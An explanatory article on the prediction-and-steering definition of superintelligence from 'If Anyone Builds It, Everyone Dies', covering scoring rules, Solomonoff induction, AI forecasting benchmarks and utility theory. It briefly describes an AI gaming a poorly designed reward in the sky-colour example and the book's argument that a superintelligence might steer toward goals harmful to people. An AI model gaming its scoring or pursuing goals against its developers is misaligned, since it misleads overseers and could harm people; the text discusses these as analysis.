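# Superintelligence as Better-Than-Human Prediction and Steering, and Whether Physics Allows It

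## The definition, the claim and the terms they use

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed any human at almost every mental task. One of several definitions divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome. A driver predicts when she expects the highway to be jammed at five o'clock, and she steers, in this sense, when she takes the back road to reach the airport on time. Under this definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all problems of both kinds.

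This definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their argument depends on the simpler claim that physics allows machines to predict and steer better than brains do. This claim is worth studying separately because a reader can accept it and still reject the book's conclusion.

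### Intelligence as a kind of work

The book defines intelligence by two kinds of work, "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world," as quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this choice by imagining a physicist who is asked what an engine is. The physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as a counterexample. Pressed for a definition, the physicist might say that an engine is anything that turns some other form of energy into motion. A rocket, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all do this, though they have very little in common on the inside. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of predicting and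 steering as an intelligence, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or something else.

Two of their examples, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish, look nothing like a person. The stock market predicts prices. Today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's because anyone who spots an error can make money by trading against it. Stockfish steers the game toward positions in which the opponent's king is in checkmate, whatever the opponent tries. Each outdoes individual humans, but only in one narrow domain.

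People can apply a definition of this kind without a theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, which treats "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that scientists do not yet understand well. People likewise made fire long before they knew the chemistry of combustion. Over the last thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none, and something about human brains accounts for this difference, whatever it is called.

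The engine comparison is imperfect because prediction and steering have no common unit. An engineer can rank engines by their power in watts, since they all deliver the same product, but a system that excels at one prediction or steering problem may be useless at the next. The two authors accept this. They answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and add that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still outclass chimpanzees.

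Their definition leaves out several things that the word "intelligence" brings to mind, including consciousness, by which they mean having subjective experiences. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they point out that a submarine travels through water without swimming as a person does, and that a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. Their best guess, which they stress is only a guess, is that a superintelligence could do without experiences too. The definition does require practical self-knowledge, because a machine that could not foresee the effects of its own behavior would be bad at predicting and steering. An older definition of superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Vinding quotes in *Consciousness*, also left consciousness open.

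The definition also doesn't require likeness to humans, so a machine that reaches right answers by an inhuman route still counts. Book learning matters only where it improves predictions or choices. In the summer of 2025, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* guessed that OpenAI's GPT-5 was less general in its reasoning than a child, although it could recite from many more textbooks. Models have advanced a good deal since then, but the example still illustrates the distinction.

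That page also defines two terms. *Superhuman AI* does better overall than the most capable individual humans across a wide range of difficult tasks, though its lead may be small and top humans may still win at a few things. *Superintelligence* (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is so far ahead that neither individuals nor organized groups of people could compete with it in any domain of practical importance. The authors mostly avoid a third term, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means AI with a wide range of human-level abilities. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their reason: "how much people disagree about what it means."

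### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about superintelligence often mix up what the word means, whether physics permits such a machine, and whether anyone will build one soon.

How to define "intelligence" is a matter of choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't object if others use the word differently in other contexts. A definition can be useful or clumsy, but no experiment could refute it. Accepting a definition also doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the thing it defines could exist. Physics forbids perpetual-motion machines, for example, even though the term is clearly defined.

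The second claim is empirical. As Kraus summarizes it, nothing in the laws of physics keeps silicon minds permanently inferior to biological ones. The evidence for or against it comes from facts about signals, heat, matter and computation. The success or failure of any particular AI company hardly bears on it.

The third claim is a forecast, made with much less confidence. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that nuclear chain reactions could work. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. Inventors do not necessarily predict their own inventions any better. According to MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight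 was fifty years away (a thousand, according to the book's supplement). The brothers flew in 1903. MIRI's own guess is that ASI within two or five years would not be surprising, but a wait of more than twenty would be. It admits that it did not use a formal method to reach these numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. This claim is stronger than saying that physics permits it but weaker than saying that it will come soon, and it does not follow from physics alone. Kraus lists their other premises: AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit motives, and AI that automates AI research could speed up the work. People leave many physically possible things unbuilt, and Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence to be one of them. They call for a worldwide halt to the research that could produce it, and AI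 Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) points out that the "if" in their title is deliberate.

The claim that physics allows superintelligence and the forecast of when it will arrive need different evidence. If a skeptic proved that the present kind of AI model will soon stop improving, the forecast date would move later, but the proof would not affect the claim about physics. Likewise, even a good argument that physics permits thinking machines is no reason to expect one by 2030.

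### What "possible" means

The second claim depends on what "possible" means, and the word has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with examples of things that cannot happen, each for a different reason. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would break a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast. A prisoner cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

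The first case concerns *logical* possibility. By the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. It is *physically* possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics, meaning that no contradiction follows from the statement and those laws together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train that travels at 150 miles per hour. The slow planes and the locked doors limit only what is *practically* possible, which changes as people invent things or find keys. Whatever is practically possible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case.

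Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence is physically possible. Taken strictly, this is a weak claim, because it means only that superintelligence wouldn't contradict the laws of physics. All the air in a room could drift into one corner without breaking those laws, though this is extremely unlikely. A useful argument for superintelligence must also show that, in their use of resources such as time, energy and space, brains fall well short of what physics allows, and that a machine could plausibly do better.

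Logic also sets some limits. No hardware could produce a predictor that is always right about everything, including the choices of people who hear its predictions and set out to defy them. But a superintelligence, as the authors define it, only has to be far better than humans, not perfect.

People also call something "possible" when nothing they know rules it out. Philosophers call this *epistemic* possibility. In this sense, Fred "cannot" be the killer once the evidence has cleared him. MIRI uses this sense when it writes that no observation or theory rules out either ASI within the next year or a stall in the progress of large language models. Both statements describe present knowledge, so new evidence could overturn either within months, whereas what the laws of physics permit does not depend on what anyone knows.

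### What such a machine would want

Even if a machine fit the definition, broke no physical law and arrived next year, it would still be an open question what it would steer toward. Yudkowsky and Soares note that two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and use their skill for opposite ends. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they observe that someone who loses to Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. That forecast works because everyone knows that Stockfish plays to win. If a powerful machine's goals are unknown, we can conclude by the same reasoning only that it will probably achieve them. Yudkowsky and Soares think its goals would be bad for people, but they need most of the rest of their book to argue this.

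The review in Reason argues that the authors settle the matter by definition, because including action in intelligence makes every sufficiently intelligent system an agent that shapes the world. Google Maps predicts commute times but cannot clear the traffic, and an economist can understand a market without directing it. The warning is fair, since proof that a machine predicts well does not show that it pursues anything. But the definition names both prediction and steering without asserting that whatever does one also does the other, and the authors' example of a predictor, the stock market, is different from their example of a steerer. It does follow that a pure predictor, however good, would not be a superintelligence in their sense.

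The authors also argue that prediction and steering are hard to separate in practice. Predicting the physical world well involves steering, because someone has to design experiments and change the plan if, for example, the magnets turn out to be too weak halfway through. The reviewer replies that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still not control the weather. That seems right, and it limits what the argument can prove. The best predictors may have to plan their own inquiries, but it takes further argument to show that they would also have goals for the wider world.

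### Brains, chips and language models

The physical argument compares brains with computers, so it uses basic terms from both. A *neuron* is a nerve cell that collects signals from many other neurons. When the combined effect of those signals is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or *spike*, along a fiber to the cells it connects to. Spikes rise and fade at different rates, so they are not quite simple on-off signals.

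A *transistor* is a tiny electronic switch. Computer chips contain billions of them, and in most chips a regular electrical pulse, the *clock*, keeps them in step. One tick is a *clock cycle*, and a chip that runs at one gigahertz completes a billion cycles per second. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with the fastest neurons, which spike roughly a hundred times per second. They base their claim that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people on this comparison.

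AI engineers measure computation in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip that runs at a billion cycles per second and finishes a million operations per cycle has a *throughput*, or total rate across all its parallel units, of 10^15 FLOP/s. Its *serial speed* is far lower. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the chip can complete at most about a billion steps per second, and its other arithmetic units can't speed up that calculation.

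A *language model* is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which start out random. During training, an automatic procedure shows the model text and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct continuation more probable. After months of training on trillions of words, the model produces fluent and often intelligent answers. Its engineers wrote the training procedure, but as Kraus remarks, nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behavior they encode.

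An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps. Most current agents are language models running in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which then proposes the next one. The loop is hand-built and interpretable, but developers now also train the model's weights on whether the agent completes its tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the same uninterpretable numbers that predict the next word. The Reason review is therefore accurate about the loop but not the model when it describes the goal-setting and planning parts of agents as hand-built and interpretable, with only the predictor coming from training.

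## Prediction: how it is scored and where machines stand

Training automatically adjusts a language model's weights to raise a score, so the designers must first decide how to score a prediction. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares show why this takes care, using the example of a developer who asks an AI to assign a number to each possible color of the sky. The developer rewards the AI in proportion to the number it gave the right answer, and the AI learns to assign enormous numbers to every color. The developer then requires the numbers to add up to at most 100 percent, which turns them into probabilities, but the AI now puts the full 100 percent on whichever color it considers most likely.

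### Why the usual grade is a logarithm

Suppose the sky has an 80 percent chance of being blue and is otherwise grey. An AI that claims 100 percent for blue scores 1 on blue days and 0 on grey days, an average of 0.80. An honest AI scores 0.8 on blue days and 0.2 on grey days, an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, an arithmetic slip that leaves out the grey days and doesn't affect the conclusion.) In general, a claim of *q* for blue scores 0.2 + 0.6*q* on average, so exaggerating the chance of blue always raises the average score, which is highest when *q* is 1.

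The remedy is to reward the AI with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. One who gave the true outcome 80 percent scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and one who gave it 20 percent scores about −1.61. Over blue and grey days, a claim of *q* now scores an average of 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). The slope, 0.8/*q* − 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.8, so the average is highest when the AI reports the honest 80 percent. That claim averages −0.50, against −0.54 for 90 percent, −0.59 for 60 percent and −0.93 for 99 percent. A claim of 100 percent averages minus infinity, because that is its score on any grey day.

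Statisticians call a grade *proper* if forecasters can do no better than to report the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score is one of many proper grades. Another is the *Brier score*, which several forecasting competitions use. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and in the sky example a forecast of exactly 80 percent again gets the best average score.

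Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithmic score because it gives the same total whether a question is asked whole or in parts. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky is blue with probability 0.7 and that, if it is blue, the ground is dry with probability 0.9, so she gives "blue and dry" a probability of 0.63. If it turns out blue and dry, her score on the whole question is ln 0.63 = −0.462. Asked in parts, she scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 for color and ln 0.9 = −0.105 for dryness, which add up to the same total. The Brier score lacks this property. If she also thinks the ground is dry with probability 0.4 under a grey sky, and we sum the squared errors over all possible answers, she scores 0.189 on the whole question and 0.200 on the parts. The logarithmic totals match because her dryness forecast takes the color into account. If color and dryness are related but she forecasts each in isolation,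 those totals can differ too.

The supplement describes the logarithm as the only rule with this property. This is true if the score is a function *f*(*p*) of only the probability *p* given to what happened, and changes smoothly with *p*. For whole and parts to agree, *f*(*xy*) must equal *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all probabilities *x* and *y*. Only multiples of the logarithm satisfy this, and the choice of multiple only sets the unit (base 2 gives bits). A separate theorem does not require whole and parts to agree. It states that when a question has three or more possible answers, the logarithm is the only smooth proper score that depends solely on the probability of the true answer, up to a change of unit and starting point.

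People sometimes have good reason to reject these conditions. A forecaster who expected 20 degrees seems to deserve more credit on a 21-degree day than on a 35-degree day, but the logarithmic score ignores how near the miss was. It also lets one overconfident answer ruin a forecaster's record forever, which not everyone wants. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there is roughly one good way to grade a given set of predictions, but somebody still has to choose the set. Most disputes about how machines compare with people are about that choice.

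### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what the best possible general predictor would do. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, represents observations as a string of zeros and ones and treats every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, where *n* is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. After every observation, the method discards the programs that printed something else. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

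After the sequence 01010101, for instance, the program "repeat 01 forever" gets far more weight than a longer one that prints 01 four times and then switches to zeros. Both fit the data perfectly, so the difference in weight comes only from their length. This weighting is a numerical version of Occam's razor.

The logarithmic score measures how well Solomonoff's weighted mixture predicts. Suppose that a computable process, possibly with randomness in it, generates the data, and that the shortest program describing the process is *K* bits long. The mixture then gives any string of observations at least about 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total score trails that of a forecaster who knew the true process from the start by at most about *K* bits, however long the forecasting goes on. If *K* is a million, the total shortfall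 is at most about a million bits, so the average shortfall per observation shrinks toward zero.

No computer can carry out the method. Calculating the weights requires determining which of the surviving programs will print another symbol and which will run forever without printing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can settle such questions. Nor can any computable predictor offer the same guarantee. For any such predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints whichever symbol it rates less likely. The predictor never gives more than 50 percent to the symbol that comes next, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. Solomonoff induction would lose only a finite total on the same sequence, because a program generates it.

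Programmers can approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer, but in general they can't tell how close they have come. The ideal also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of a translator between them. This difference is negligible after a billion observations but can matter a lot after ten.

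### Whether good predictors agree

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that two minds with the same starting information will tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve, because there is one good way to score predictions and one reality to check them against. For example, any good method for forecasting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or darkness rather than plaid.

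Predicting the tosses of a fair coin shows what the claim requires. Anna starts out as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so she gives heads a 50 percent chance. Ben starts out as if he had seen eight heads and two tails, so he gives it 80 percent. After ten tosses with five heads, Anna is still at 50 percent and Ben has come down to 65. After a thousand tosses with five hundred heads, he is at 50.3. Carla, who is certain that the true chance is 80 percent, will still say 80 percent after a million tosses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. They showed that if two reasoners update correctly on the same growing body of data, and agree at the outset on which events are impossible, their predictions eventually merge, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

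Good forecasters can also disagree because they have different information. Suppose someone knows only that it rains on 30 percent of April days, and forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. Her forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as she says they will. Her neighbor, who has access to radar, says 5 percent on some mornings and 90 percent on others, and may be equally well calibrated. The neighbor gets a better logarithmic score, but both are making honest use of what they know.

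Political events mostly happen once, so forecasters have little data to bring them into agreement. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally highly credentialed analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. These analysts may not have been good predictors, in which case their disagreement doesn't refute the claim that good predictors converge. But if "good" means "close to the truth," that claim is nearly true by definition, as the supplement comes close to admitting. It is more informative about predictions of tomorrow's sky than about predictions of the next war. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, especially among AI systems that learned from much the same text and may have picked up the same mistakes.

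### Machines against superforecasters: ForecastBench

Tetlock later helped run a project that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. He called the most accurate of them *superforecasters*, and they are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, compares the two on ForecastBench. Each round of this test has 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so an AI cannot have read the answers. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are *market questions*, taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events. The design responds to a number of earlier papers that, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, claimed language models beat superforecasters, based on questions whose answers were already known.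 In such tests it is hard to be sure that nothing about the outcome leaked into the model's training or its search results.

Superforecasters led the ForecastBench table in October 2025 with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best language model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, about as much as language models improve in a year, and extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

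Parity likely came a little sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. These tests found no significant difference in accuracy, but that doesn't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

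Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. Such leads can be short-lived. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that table in March 2026, but three of them had dropped back below by mid-April.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its criticisms are matters of record. Its main criticism, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since. Only a statistical adjustment connects the two sets of forecasts. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, though Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. About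 eight people answered each question, compared with at least sixteen in a basic commercial job.

In one way, though, the design favors the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd.

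The market questions raise a further difficulty because forecasters could see the market's estimate. When ForecastBench's organizers gave GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting every market price unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. On this index, the copier would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

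Of the 527 entries with enough finished market questions to test, 442 did demonstrably worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beats the price if tested alone. ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

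This makes the parity on market questions harder to interpret, although it favors neither side, since the superforecasters saw the prices too. The best machine and the best people both seem to add a little to what a crowd already knew, but the human estimate rests on only 57 resolved market questions. It is still unclear how well either would do on questions that no market has priced.

In a *Financial Times* test cited by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own output, it relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market. In September 2025, for example, they correctly forecast a rate cut with 100 percent confidence, while the market-implied chance was in the low nineties. But the extra confidence improved their logarithmic score by less than 0.1, and the penalty would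 have been infinite if the bank had held rates steady. One correct forecast at 100 percent is therefore little evidence of good judgment.

### Machines against professionals: Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the two-year-old baseline by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for early 2026. The human team consisted of ten "Pros" chosen for their forecasting records. The bot team consisted of the ten AI forecasters, out of 173 entrants, that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. The Pros had three days for each of the 99 shared questions and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

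For each question in the match, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave the true outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the true outcome 18 percent less probability than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the truth, compared with the Pros' |
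|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given; p = 0.935 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros led all these competitions "by a large margin," but that no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons. Individual Pros still have an edge. In the summer, four of the ten beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

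Two predictors can have nearly equal average scores and still make different forecasts, as these two teams did. Metaculus reports that in the spring the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and he cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He attributes the bots' success mainly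 to the amount of research they can do. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's models read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question. He also lists flaws in the models, including overconfidence and occasional misuse of probability, which human forecasters share.

All of these questions are resolved clearly and fairly soon, and most are only about whether or when something will happen. Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen *if* they do something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts he spoke to still placed them below top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still. A stock market crash might be more likely if a given party wins, but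 only because a bad economy helps that party to win. Researchers can't rerun an election to check whether the result affects the market, so the institute is testing forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that it can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. The best human and machine forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Weather

Weather forecasting has much better data than politics, with many measurements every day and decades of records. AI competes with other software in this field. A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it will change in each cell of a grid covering the globe. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state tends to follow another.

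The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, which is among the best in the world. AIFS went into regular service in February 2025. A second version, added in July, produces an *ensemble*, meaning many forecasts from slightly different starting points, whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS does better than the physics model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 percent lower at up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25 percent for the ensemble version. Beyond some horizon, neither kind of model can forecast accurately because the weather is chaotic.

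Average scores hide some weaknesses in forecasting storms. AIFS predicts a tropical cyclone's track substantially better but tends to underestimate its strength. When Storm Hans hit the southern Alps in April 2025, up to 446 millimeters of rain fell in a single day. Both ensembles underpredicted the heaviest falls, and according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #185*, the AI seemed to miss by more. A likely reason is its coarser grid, whose points are about 30 kilometers apart instead of 9. However, slides by Haiden (2026) show that outside the tropics AIFS typically made 10 to 20 percent fewer large errors in winter temperature, though it was not always ahead over Europe. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so these figures describe earlier versions.

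The comparison also shows that a forecast's score can depend on what it is checked against. Nobody measures the whole atmosphere, so forecasters often check a forecast against an *analysis*, a best estimate that a physics model helps to produce. The AI ensemble can look worse than the conventional system in the first days of a forecast when scored against that system's own analyses, but not when scored against measurements from weather stations and balloons. At higher altitudes, some of its temperature forecasts are worse against both the analyses and the balloon measurements, though the gap is smaller against the balloons.

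AIFS depends on the physics-based forecasting it outperforms. It learned from reconstructions of past weather that a physics model helped to make, and it starts each forecast from the conventional system's estimate of current conditions. ECMWF has shown that a learned method can extract more from the same information. We can learn little about human forecasters from these results, because people had stopped competing with computers at this task long before AI arrived.

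### The next word

Machines passed people first at predicting text, the task on which developers train language models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people do this in 1951 by having them guess a text one letter at a time. He estimated from the number of guesses they needed that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of surprise per letter for a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters. A random choice among 26 letters and a space would carry 4.75 bits.

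*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models at predicting the next *token*, the word or word fragment that these models read as a unit. In one experiment, participants guessed the next token of a passage from the web. The other was meant to estimate something like a logarithmic score. Because nobody can assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens by hand, the researchers showed participants the true token next to a plausible alternative, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated the full score from the answers. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even relatively small models from the GPT-3 family of 2020.

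The test favored the models, which had trained only for this task, on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The participants had practiced for minutes or hours, and fragments of words are an unnatural unit for people. But the gap was large enough that a fairer test would probably not have reversed it.

Those small models could not hold a sensible conversation for long or do much arithmetic, so a machine can beat people at predicting text without being intelligent in any wider sense. This is partly because the score is an average over every token. Most tokens depend on grammar, spelling and habits of phrasing, which a model can learn from large amounts of text. A few depend on understanding what the text is about, such as the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story or the last line of a calculation. A model can get many of these wrong and still score better than a reader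 who gets them right.

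## Steering: how it is measured and where machines stand

We can grade a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but to grade a choice we also have to know what the chooser wanted. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, whose tastes are the opposite. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake.

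Most of the skill in steering carries over from one destination to another. A driving instructor can teach pupils without knowing where they will want to go. But skill doesn't make one destination more correct than another, which is a problem for engineers. If an AI makes bad predictions, more data and computing power may fix them, since all good predictors converge on the same facts. The extra data and computing power can also make an AI better at reaching its destination, but they don't change that destination to one its developers would prefer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers lack a simple, ungameable score for whether an AI is trying to go where they want.

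### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome is enough to describe what an agent wants. Their theorem is about *lotteries*. A lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70 percent chance of pepperoni and a 30 percent chance of pineapple. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

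- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals. If it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- *Independence*: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

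If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a *utility function* *u* that gives each outcome *ω* a number, such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ L(*ω*) *u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ M(*ω*) *u*(*ω*),

where L(*ω*) is the probability of *ω* under L. In words, the agent behaves as if it always chose the lottery with the higher average, or *expected*, utility.

Suppose we set Alice's utility for pepperoni at 1 and for pineapple at 0. To find her utility for plain cheese, we offer her a choice between cheese and a gamble that gives her pepperoni with probability *p* and pineapple otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, her utility for cheese is 0.7. We can then predict that she will refuse to swap a cheese pizza for a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to the freezing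 and boiling points of water. Any other zero point and unit would describe her choices equally well, so we can't compare her 0.7 with a 0.7 of Bob's.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the theorem roughly as the claim that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. An inefficient agent, roughly, gives something up for nothing in return or passes up a free gain. Their version goes a little beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together from a longer list of axioms.

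The usual illustration is a *money pump*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a creature that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, it will pay a tiny sum to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple, so it ends up where it started but with less money.

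The supplement's example is Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher later offers to fetch the grapes for a pittance, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid the rabbit, and if he didn't, he wasted energy on the leap. His failure to get the grapes has changed his belief about how they taste. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind that does any difficult task very well must, at least implicitly, both form beliefs and satisfy preferences. We can grade the beliefs for accuracy, but the preferences could be anything. They grant that no finite mind is perfectly efficient.

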